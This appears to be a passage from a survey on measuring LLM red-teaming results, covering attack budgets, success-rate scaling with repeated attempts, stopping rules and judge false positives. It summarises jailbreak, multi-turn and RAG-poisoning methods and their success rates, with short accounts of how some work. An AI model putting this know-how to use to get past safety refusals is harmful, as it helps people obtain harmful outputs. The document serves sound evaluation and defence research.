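Tokens are easier to count than FLOPs, and providers charge by the token. A token count also includes usage that a count of attempts leaves out. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from a library of 30 known jailbreaks and allows five attempts per harmful request. The simplest scheduler tries the attacks in order of past success. A more elaborate one has GPT-4o rank the attacks for each request and adjusts the ranking as results come in.

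Against GPT-5.2, the elaborate scheduler reduced the average number of attempts from 2.60 to 2.40 and the attack tokens per request from 3,535 to 2,446. Success within five attempts rose from 77% to 79.8%. But the ranking used another 11,885 tokens per request, bringing the total to about four times the simple scheduler's.

About 90% of the ranking's input came from a cache, a store of text that the model had already processed, and providers usually charge less for these tokens. Even if cached tokens were free, the remaining tenth would add about 1,200 tokens and cancel the saving. A third scheduler, which updated its success estimates by a statistical rule and made no ranking calls, used 2,426 attack tokens and succeeded on 77.6% of requests. The language model's ranking therefore raised the success rate by about two percentage points and used nearly 12,000 tokens per request.

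The most expensive component varies by system. In *AMT-X* (2026), which tests models through conversations, the attacker model accounted for 31% of the fees and the six target models for the rest. In *AutoRISE* (2026), judging accounted for 54–72% of the fees because three judges scored every sample. Counting only attacker and target calls would therefore leave out most of the fees in *AutoRISE*.

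Query budgets often exclude preparation. *AutoPI* (2026) compares attackers that use prompt injection against AI agents. One is a model that its developers had trained in three stages against other targets, using about 90,000 target calls. None of those calls would count toward a budget set per attack goal. Another attacker needed only 633 calls to prepare its library of attacks.

The more goals the attacker reuses the result for, the less the 90,000 training calls matter. They add 90 calls per goal over 1,000 goals, close to the entire limit that He and colleagues allowed, but only 0.09 per goal over a million. The operator of the final target would see none of these calls, since the training used other models.

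*AutoPI* gives every attacker it compares the same budget of 147 million generated tokens. This is fairer than allowing an equal number of attempts when one attacker writes much more than another, though it doesn't count the text that the models only read.

### Ten interactions instead of fifty

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation, so the budget includes additional messages, retries of failed messages and restarts of the conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five such attacks on 159 harmful requests under a generous and a limited budget. The generous budget kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 interactions with the target. The limited budget allowed ten interactions, with at most three retries per message and no restarts.

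They also checked how the choice of judge affected the results. Each attack has its own judge, and some judges are lenient, so they made a stricter count by requiring three judges to agree. The results for GPT-5 follow.

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
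| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack ranks first in the first column and third in the last, while Crescendo rises from last to second. Under the limited budget, Chain of Attack dropped 35 percentage points and XTeaming dropped 25. This fits their design, since both rely on going back or starting again after a failure. The limited setting tightened the limits on retries, restarts and interactions together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

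The budget limit lowered Foot-In-The-Door's score by about six points, and stricter judging lowered it by another 58. An equal budget alone would not have made this comparison fair.

Small differences in these results are unreliable. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank. A smaller budget can't help an attack if everything else stays the same, so the five-point rise probably comes from chance or other differences in the settings.

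### One passage instead of five

For poisoned passages, the resource that matters most is often the write budget, the number of passages an attacker may place in the collection for one question. Zou and colleagues found that success rose with each added passage up to five, then levelled off because their retriever returned only five passages.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, ran the same attack with one passage per question and no defence. It succeeded on 34% of the questions from Natural Questions, 33% from HotpotQA and 14% from MS-MARCO. The original rates, with five passages, were all above 90%.

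The write budget can't explain the whole fall. Zhao and colleagues used a newer target model, Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the original figures come from PaLM 2. They also used a language model as judge and counted a success only if the answer endorsed the false claim, a stricter test than the text match Zou and colleagues used.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested the same attack under conditions between these two set-ups. They kept Llama 3 8B as the target model and changed the number of passages and the judge separately. All three studies used the same retriever and gave the model five passages.

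| Study | Passages planted | Target model | Judge | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | Text match | 97% | 99% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 5 | Llama 3 8B | Text match | 92% | 96% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 1 | Llama 3 8B | Text match | 64% | 60% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 1 | Llama 3 8B | Language model | 42% | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 34% | 33% |

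Going down the table, the success rate falls by 28 points on Natural Questions and 36 on HotpotQA with the smaller write budget, and by another 22 and 25 with the stricter judge. The target models account for little of the drop. These shares are approximate, partly because the judge left nine of the 100 HotpotQA answers undecided and the table counts those as failures. MS-MARCO, where the drop was largest, had no such intermediate test.

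The extra passages seem to work mainly by crowding out genuine ones, rather than by repeating the false claim. When Dahal and Xiong planted five passages on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 96 questions. In all 96 cases, at least one of the planted passages could produce the false answer without the other four.

If crowding out is the reason, extra planted passages should help less in a system that gives the model more sources. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports results consistent with this for a system that answers questions about building rules. Going from one planted passage to five raised the success rate from 16.0% to 21.8% in one group of questions and from 10.7% to 26.7% in another. In the first group, answers based on five planted passages cited 12 references on average, so most of the sources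 were still genuine. These rates understate the damage, because with five planted passages about 60% of the answers in both groups lacked the correct value.

Two attacks with the same write budget can still use different amounts of resources. *ToxicRAG* allows every attack in its main comparison one document per question, but doesn't fully equalise document length or the number of attacker calls. Zhao and colleagues also limit every attack to one passage, and their own reached 82% on Natural Questions, compared with 34% for the method of Zou and colleagues. But the attacker of Zhao and colleagues queries the target six times before writing the passage, while the attacker of Zou and colleagues never queries it, so some of the 48-point gap may come from those six queries.

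## How success grows with the number of attempts

How much an attacker gains from six extra queries, or from a hundred, depends on how quickly success grows with the number of attempts. ASR@B is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once within B attempts. One attempt here means one adversarial text, one reply from the model under test and one verdict from the judge. With M goals, let s_ij be 1 if the judge counts attempt j on goal i as a success, and 0 if not. Then

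$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max(s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iB}).$$

ASR@1 is the one-shot success rate. ASR@B can't fall as B grows, because a later failure doesn't cancel an earlier success. For the same reason, ASR@B doesn't measure how reliably the successful text works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), successful requests worked only about 20% of the time when they were sent again.

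An evaluator who has recorded n independent attempts on a goal, c of them successful, can estimate the chance of success within any smaller number of attempts B. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula,

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{B}\Big/\binom{n}{B}.$$

The ratio is the chance that B attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 78%. The formula doesn't work when B is larger than n, so predicting the success of a bigger attack from a smaller test requires an assumption about how success grows with the number of attempts.

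### The same chance for every goal

The simplest assumption is that every attempt on every goal succeeds with the same probability p, and that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the chances of the next one. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all B attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^B. The attacker reaches the goal unless that happens, which gives

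$$\text{ASR@}B = 1 - (1-p)^B.$$

If p is 10%, five attempts give a success rate of 41% and 50 attempts give 99.5%.

Measured success rates often rise much more slowly than the formula implies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With p = 4.7%, the formula gives a fairly close 38% for ten attempts, but 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, where the formula gives practically 100%.

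The formula fails because an average p hides the differences between goals. Suppose an attacker wants false answers to ten questions about the city. Five have a p of 19.9%, and the other five have a p of 0.1%. The average p, and therefore the one-shot success rate, is still 10%. After 50 attempts on each question, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the five easy goals but has only a 5% chance of having succeeded on each hard one. ASR@50 is therefore about 52%, not the 99.5% that the formula gives. For the same average p, any spread between goals lowers the success rate at two or more attempts, because a second success on an easy goal adds nothing.

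### The power law in Best-of-N sampling

The usual description of this slower growth comes from Best-of-N sampling. Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations, with 41% within 100 copies and with 78% within 10,000. The last hundredfold increase in attempts didn't quite double the success rate. For most of the models they tested, the results lay close to a power law,

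$$-\log(\text{ASR@}B) = a\,B^{-b},$$

with constants a and b that differ between models. Once the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of goals that the attacker has not reached. The law then means that this share shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts doubles.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The predictions for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

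A power law is surprising here because the chance that every attempt on a single goal fails, (1 − p)^B, falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained it by the way p varies across goals. They proved that the chance of failure, averaged over goals, follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. This means there must be enough nearly impossible goals, in the right proportions. The attacker succeeds on the easy goals early, and after that the curve depends on harder and harder ones.

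Their explanation also covers an exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, where the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every request within its limit on attempts, so there were none of the nearly impossible requests that slow the rise in success against other models.

### A different chance for each goal

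*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. The paper assumes that p varies across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range 0 to 1 with parameters α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and the average p is α/(α + β).

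Each goal keeps its own p throughout, and attempts are independent. The share of goals still unreached after B attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^B over the distribution, which works out as

$$1 - \text{ASR@}B = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+B)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+B)}.$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole (for a whole number n, Γ(n) is (n − 1)!). When B is large, the second fraction is close to B^(−α), so

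$$\text{ASR@}B \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,B^{-\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues write N for the number of attempts, so their name for this quantity is ASR@N.

The parameter α controls how fast the unreached share shrinks. Ten times as many attempts multiply that share by 10^(−α), which is 0.1 if α is 1 but about 0.4 if α is 0.4. A small α means that many goals have a p close to zero, so growth is slow at large budgets. This follows from Feng and colleagues' formula, although they at one point describe a small α as a sign of rapid growth. β doesn't affect the long-run rate, but for a given α, a larger β means a lower average p, so the attacker needs more attempts to reach the same success rate.

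Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The average p is then 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but about 15% of the goals have a p above 20%, and about 30% have a p below 1%. Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69, so the approximation gives 1 − 1.69 × 100^(−0.4), or about 73%, at 100 attempts and 89% at 1,000.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has p = 9.1% | p varies, exact formula | p varies, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
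| 1 | 9% | 9% | −69% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The approximation is useless for one attempt and poor for ten. Feng and colleagues correct it by replacing B with B + β + (α − 1)/2, which here adds 3.7 to the number of attempts. The corrected version gives 9% at one attempt and 41% at ten, the same as the exact formula.

The two assumptions differ most when the attacker wants to reach nearly all the goals. If every goal had a p of 9.1%, 32 attempts per goal would give a 95% success rate, but with the Beta distribution it takes about 6,600.

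Growth slows because the goals that remain are the hard ones. After B failures, the average p of the remaining goals is α/(α + β + B). In the example, this average falls from 9.1% before the first attempt to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100. No individual goal's p changes, although these results could make the target look as if it were becoming more resistant.

The average number of attempts, which both Zou and colleagues and He and colleagues report, also depends on the hard goals. If the attacker stops at the first success, the same attack in this example averages about 40 attempts per goal with a limit of 100 and about 172 with a limit of 1,000. The average is therefore hard to interpret without the limit.

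### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three jailbreak attacks, two target models and two judges. One attack was Best-of-N sampling. In the other two, a trained attacker model wrote a new text for each attempt. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true success rates, then gave the method only 100 of them.

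The method estimates α from the number of successes on each goal. It then starts from the observed ASR@100 and extends the curve,

$$\text{ASR@}1000 \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}100)\left(\frac{100}{1000}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The predictions had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline.

The baseline also allows for differences between goals. It puts each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^B as p and averages the results. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so the baseline predicts that it will never succeed. But a goal with a true success rate of 1% fails 100 times in a row more than a third of the time, and almost certainly succeeds within 1,000 attempts. The baseline's predictions were too low in eleven of the twelve combinations.

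The Beta method's errors were much smaller, but its estimates were too low in nine of the twelve cases. Its largest error was six points, for Best-of-N sampling against GPT-4.1 mini. Underestimating an attacker is less safe for a defender than overestimating one.

The formula can also be inverted to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Best-of-N sampling took 484 attempts per goal to reach 95% success on Llama 3.1 8B, and the estimate based on 200 attempts was 466. For two other combinations of attack and model, the estimates were 19% too high and 12% too low.

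Differences in α can explain why which of two attacks has the higher success rate sometimes depends on the budget, as it did for TAP and Best-of-N in the tests by He and colleagues. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the ADV-LLM attack had a higher success rate than Best-of-N sampling with a single attempt, but Best-of-N overtook it at 15 attempts. With one of the judges, the fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for Best-of-N. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for Best-of-N.

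An evaluator with a limited number of attempts may do better to test more goals than to make more attempts at each one. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals. When they used only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.9.

Kazdan and colleagues had already fitted a Beta distribution in much the same way, and concentrated their attempts on the hardest goals. They object to the straight-line fits that Hughes and colleagues used. The points on a success curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are more precise than others. A slope measured in a small test may also change as the number of attempts grows. In their experiments, straight-line fits to small samples often predicted success rates above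 100%.

In a statistical check by Feng and colleagues, the Beta distribution adequately described nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline, or too many goals succeeded almost always or almost never for the distribution to fit well.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the Beta prediction over a longer range, with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests against two small Qwen models. The attack added random noise to the target's internal representation of the request. This requires full access to the target, but the attempts are independent, as the Beta method assumes. Under a Beta distribution, the rate at which the unreached share shrinks levels off at α. Biroli found that it kept increasing, and proposed a distribution with fewer nearly impossible requests. Biroli fitted this distribution to results from 100 noisy copies of each request,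 with 300 replies to each copy. In a separate run of up to 10,000 copies with one reply each, it predicted the unreached share at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one target and almost 2 on the other. Biroli's distribution also predicted better than the Beta method under a stricter judge, which matters because a human audit found that few of the replies the main judge counted as successes were harmful.

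The two predictions often differ too little to matter in practice. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By then, about one goal in a thousand was still unreached, which is less than one goal in a set of 400.

Biroli also notes that a short list of goals can make an attack appear to accelerate suddenly. Once the attacker has reached nearly all the goals, the curve depends on the single hardest one, and the unreached share falls exponentially. With a longer list, this exponential fall would begin later.

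### Other goals and impossible goals

The fitted α and β are specific to a set of goals, as well as to an attack, a target and a judge. Feng and colleagues warn that a different mix of goals may change both parameters and every prediction based on them. A curve fitted to questions about closing days and ticket prices may be wrong for questions about building permits, where the city's chatbot may have more pages that contradict a false claim.

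The Beta distribution also implies that every goal will succeed eventually. Some goals may instead have a p of exactly zero, for instance because a filter blocks every version of a request. With poisoned passages, this happens if the retriever never returns the planted document, whatever the attacker writes in it. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to cover such cases. If a share π of the goals is impossible,

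$$\text{ASR@}B \approx (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,B^{-\alpha}\right),$$

and the success rate can never exceed 1 − π. If 10% of the goals are impossible and the rest follow the distribution in the worked example, the success rate at 1,000 attempts is 80% instead of 89%, and it levels off at 90%.

A run of failures can't prove that a goal is impossible. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail about 5% of the time.

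The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fit the idea that some goals are impossible fairly well. A Beta distribution that matches the success rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100, but the reported rate is 63%. If 37% of the goals were impossible and all the others had a p of 7.5%, the success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. However, the curve up to 100 attempts would be nearly the same if those 37% had a very small p instead. A test with 1,000 or more attempts could help to distinguish the two cases, since the success rate would stay at 63% if the remaining goals were impossible and would probably rise if they were only very hard.

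### When each draft depends on the last

For a rewriting loop, the most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. The loop of Zou and colleagues comes close to satisfying it, because it starts afresh after each failure. In *ToxicRAG* and in the jailbreaks of Chao and colleagues, the attacker model reads the text that failed, so p can change from one attempt to the next. The probability that all B attempts on a goal fail is then

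$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_B),$$

where p_j is the chance that attempt j succeeds after j − 1 failures.

Success grows faster than the Beta method predicts if the attacker model learns from its failures, because p_j rises, and more slowly if the model keeps revising a hopeless draft, because p_j falls. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that build on earlier attempts from their method, giving the attack of Chao and colleagues as an example, and Biroli excludes them too.

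In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Cortés-Delgado and colleagues (2026) measured how success grew with the number of attempts in a loop of this kind. Their attacker model wrote each new text after reading up to two earlier ones, with their scores and the judge's reasons. It had up to 100 attempts on each of 50 harmful requests. The judge scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a fully harmful answer. The table shows the share of requests that reached a score of at least 4, or a score of 5, within a given number of attempts. The paper's labels "ASR@4" and "ASR@5" refer to these scores, not to numbers of attempts.

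| Target model | Score of at least 4, within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 | Score of 5, within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |

More resistant targets needed more attempts. Ten attempts were enough for every request on Qwen3 8B at the lower threshold, but for only 40% on gpt-oss-120b, where reaching 90% took 100 attempts. A limit of ten attempts would therefore have partly protected gpt-oss-120b but not Qwen3 8B. Of the two targets in between, Llama 3.1 70B was easier to attack than gpt-oss-20b if a score of 4 counts as success, but harder if only a 5 does.

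At the lower threshold, the gains shrank quickly. On gpt-oss-120b, the first ten attempts raised the success rate by an average of four percentage points each, the next 40 by less than one point each, and the last 50 by about a third of a point each. A Beta curve through the success rates at 10 and 50 attempts predicts 84% at 100, or 42 of the 50 requests. The loop succeeded on 45, so ignoring the dependence between attempts would have caused only a small error here.

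The results for a full score of 5 on the same target look different. Success rose by 18 percentage points between attempts 10 and 50, and by 26 points between attempts 50 and 100. If every request had a fixed p, the expected gain per attempt could never increase, and the figures at 10 and 50 attempts would allow at most 68.5% at 100, but the loop reached 72%. Perhaps the attacker model was learning from earlier scores, but the excess is less than two requests out of 50, so it may well be chance.

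Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that large budgets are often inefficient because most of the gains come early. This fairly describes the results at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, an evaluator who stopped after 50 attempts would have reported a success rate of 46% instead of 72% for gpt-oss-120b, and 68% instead of 90% for Llama 3.1 70B.

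## How stopping rules change the measured result

A stopping rule determines when a run ends and usually which attempt counts as the result. An attacker can stop at the first attempt judged successful, make every permitted attempt and count any success, or keep only the last or the best-scoring text. The same attempts can produce very different success rates depending on the rule.

### Ten questions, five attempts each

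Suppose an evaluator tries five times to get a false answer to each of ten questions about the city, and records the judge's verdict each time.

| Question | Attempt 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum's closing day | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bus fare | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Year the bridge opened | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Library hours | no | no | yes | no | yes |
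| Parking fee | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Price of the swimming pool | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Each of four others | no | no | no | no | no |

| What the evaluator counts | Success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt on each question | 20% | 10 |
| Any success, stopping at the first | 60% | 33 |
| Any success, running every attempt | 60% | 50 |
| Only the last attempt | 30% | 50 |
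| The share of all attempts | 28% | 50 |

Stopping at the first success gives the same attack success rate (ASR) as running every attempt and takes a third fewer attempts. But the log then contains one success each for the museum and bridge attacks, although the museum attack worked every time and the bridge attack worked once in five attempts.

The loop of Zou and colleagues combines two of the rules. It stops at the first draft that passes, and if 50 drafts fail, it keeps the last one. Other attacks discard attempts before the final scoring. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) tested a rewriting attack that ran five separate searches per request and could produce 25 replies in total. Only the final revision from each search was eligible for scoring, so up to 20 replies had no effect on the result.

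"Best-scoring" can also mean either the best template overall or the best template for each question. If the five attempts in the example were five fixed templates, each used on all ten questions, the best single template would succeed on 30% of them. Choosing the best template separately for each question would give 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first figure and others use it for the second.

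Published attacks differ in the same way. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against seven multi-turn jailbreaks and kept each attack's original protocol.

| Attack | Limit per harmful request | Stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| XTeaming | 3 strategies of up to 7 turns | No |
| Crescendo | 3 conversations of up to 10 rounds | No |
| ActorAttack | 3 planned conversations | Yes |
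| Foot-In-The-Door | 3 conversations of up to 35 queries | Yes |
| ICON | 6 attempts | Yes |
| AMA | 3 streams of 3 rewriting rounds | Yes |
| Chain of Attack | 3 parallel streams of up to 10 iterations | Yes |

Miah and colleagues warn that the resulting success rates are not always comparable. The rates are hard to compare because Crescendo gets three chances while Chain of Attack gets up to 30 iterations. Stopping early leaves the success rate unchanged but does affect average resource use, since XTeaming runs all three strategies even when the first one works.

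### How false positives build up

Every further attempt also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If an attack never truly reaches a goal, and the judge wrongly accepts a share f of its failed attempts, the formula for independent attempts, with f in place of p, gives the chance of at least one false success within B attempts:

$$1-(1-f)^B.$$

| Wrongly accepted per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 50 | 100 |
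|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, it has a 39% chance of marking the goal as reached within 50 attempts even when all of them fail. To keep that chance at 5%, the judge can wrongly accept only about one failure in a thousand. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence requires testing the judge on about 3,000 known failures without a mistake. Chao and colleagues compared their six judges on 100 examples, which is enough to rule out a very bad judge but not enough to show that one is accurate enough for a run of 50 attempts.

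The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of text, so some goals quickly get a false success and others never do. Nguyen and colleagues found an example in an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored the content gave it 2.7%. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

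Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition without any attack. They sent 50 harmful requests, word for word, to Llama 2 7B and tested both one reply and 100 replies per request. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted a success.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
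| Language model with scoring instructions | 50% |
| Reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

More than half of the successes counted by the phrase search were therefore probably false, and some of those replies were incoherent. But the human reader also found that the success rate rose from zero to about 42%, so repetition did produce some real failures. The 42% is a rough figure because the reading was informal and followed no written criteria.

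In a larger human check, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 replies to five jailbreak methods, all of which an automatic judge had scored as harmful. Human labellers rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports that the number of replies falls from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end, so 22% is probably right. On a balanced set of replies, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. These replies were harder to classify than average because one judge had already scored them as harmful, but a success rate depends on exactly such replies.

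False positives inflated the success rate of best-of-N sampling the most, because it makes many attempts. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

### When a false success ends the run

Stopping the attack at a false positive can also prevent a real success later. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of truly working, and the judge accepts every real success but also 1% of the failures. If the attack stops at the first accepted reply, with a limit of 50 attempts, the reported success rate is 78%.

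A careful evaluator might then have people read the accepted replies and discard the false positives. That leaves a success rate of 52%, which is too low because some runs stopped at a false positive before reaching a real success. With a perfect judge, the attack would have succeeded on 64% of the goals. The evaluator can recover that figure only from a log of all 50 attempts per goal.

*REPRO* (2026), which reports success rates of 100% for an automated jailbreak method, acknowledges this weakness. When the judge wrongly accepts a reply, the software records the case as solved and never checks it again. The researchers later re-scored the accepted replies using the instructions from two public benchmarks and found no false positives. They concede that this doesn't put an upper limit on the share of false successes, because the judge being tested had guided the search that produced the replies.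 Human readers who had no part in the search could estimate that share by checking a random sample of the replies.

### The formula for judge error

For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true success rate α and the one an evaluator can expect to measure:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. FPR, the false positive rate (called f above), is the share of failures that it accepts.

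This formula can give different results for two equally vulnerable targets. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, both targets have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures follow if the judge accepts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures on one target, but 90% and 30% on the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both targets.

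Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error on other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may also cause more false positives than attacks in ordinary language, because they can lead the target to produce replies that look harmful but contain nothing useful.

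An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For the target with a measured rate of 60%, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that are real successes. Here the precision is 75%, so the corrected rate is 45%. That is five points too low because the correction removes the false successes without adding back the real ones the judge missed.

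Neither correction can be applied directly to ASR@B. The evaluator has to apply the formula to each attempt before working out the chance of at least one accepted reply, and the error rates may change as a rewriting loop moves towards texts that the judge scores highly.

### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of an unfair comparison from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. This jailbreak leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings the target uses to generate its reply. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, which uses the target's gradients to improve a string of text added to the request.

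Generation Exploitation generated 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG refined its text for 500 steps and then got one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a comparable chance by counting the attack as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate texts succeeds.

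They then tested how much the settings mattered by collecting 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose steadily with the temperature. At low temperatures the target gives nearly the same reply each time, so a request that fails once will probably fail all 49 times. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never succeeded have a small chance on each attempt, which makes at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

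In another test, Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, received 160 unmodified requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Within 50 replies per request, 83% of the requests had succeeded at least once. The comparison had allowed only one reply to each unmodified request and reported a 31% success rate. Its best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%. Much of the apparent advantage of those jailbreaks may therefore have come from extra tries.

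The 83% is a poor measure of danger because the judge differed from the one in the published comparison, the temperature was unusually high, and many of the requests were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of the relevant usage policy. Nguyen and colleagues measured about 42% within 100 replies, at an ordinary temperature and on more clearly harmful requests, which is better evidence that repetition alone can defeat an old model's refusals.

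Changing the stopping rule can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared the rewriting attack with DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed fictional scenario. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with five searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception on 32% with a single reply. When each attack was allowed at most five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, so the limit on replies may explain only part of its fall.

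### One success and repeatable success

A text that has succeeded once may still fail most of the time. Suppose an attacker tries 50 passages in turn, each of which would mislead the chatbot 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 92%. The passage that succeeds has worked in its only trial, but it will still mislead the chatbot only 5% of the time.

Choosing the best-scoring text also inflates the measured success rate. If the attacker tests each of 50 passages five times, and each has a true success rate of 20%, there is a 95% chance that the best one succeeds in at least three of its five tests. Its measured rate is then at least 60%, or three times the true rate. The attacker chose that passage for a high score that was due to luck, so the same tests can't also measure how well it works.

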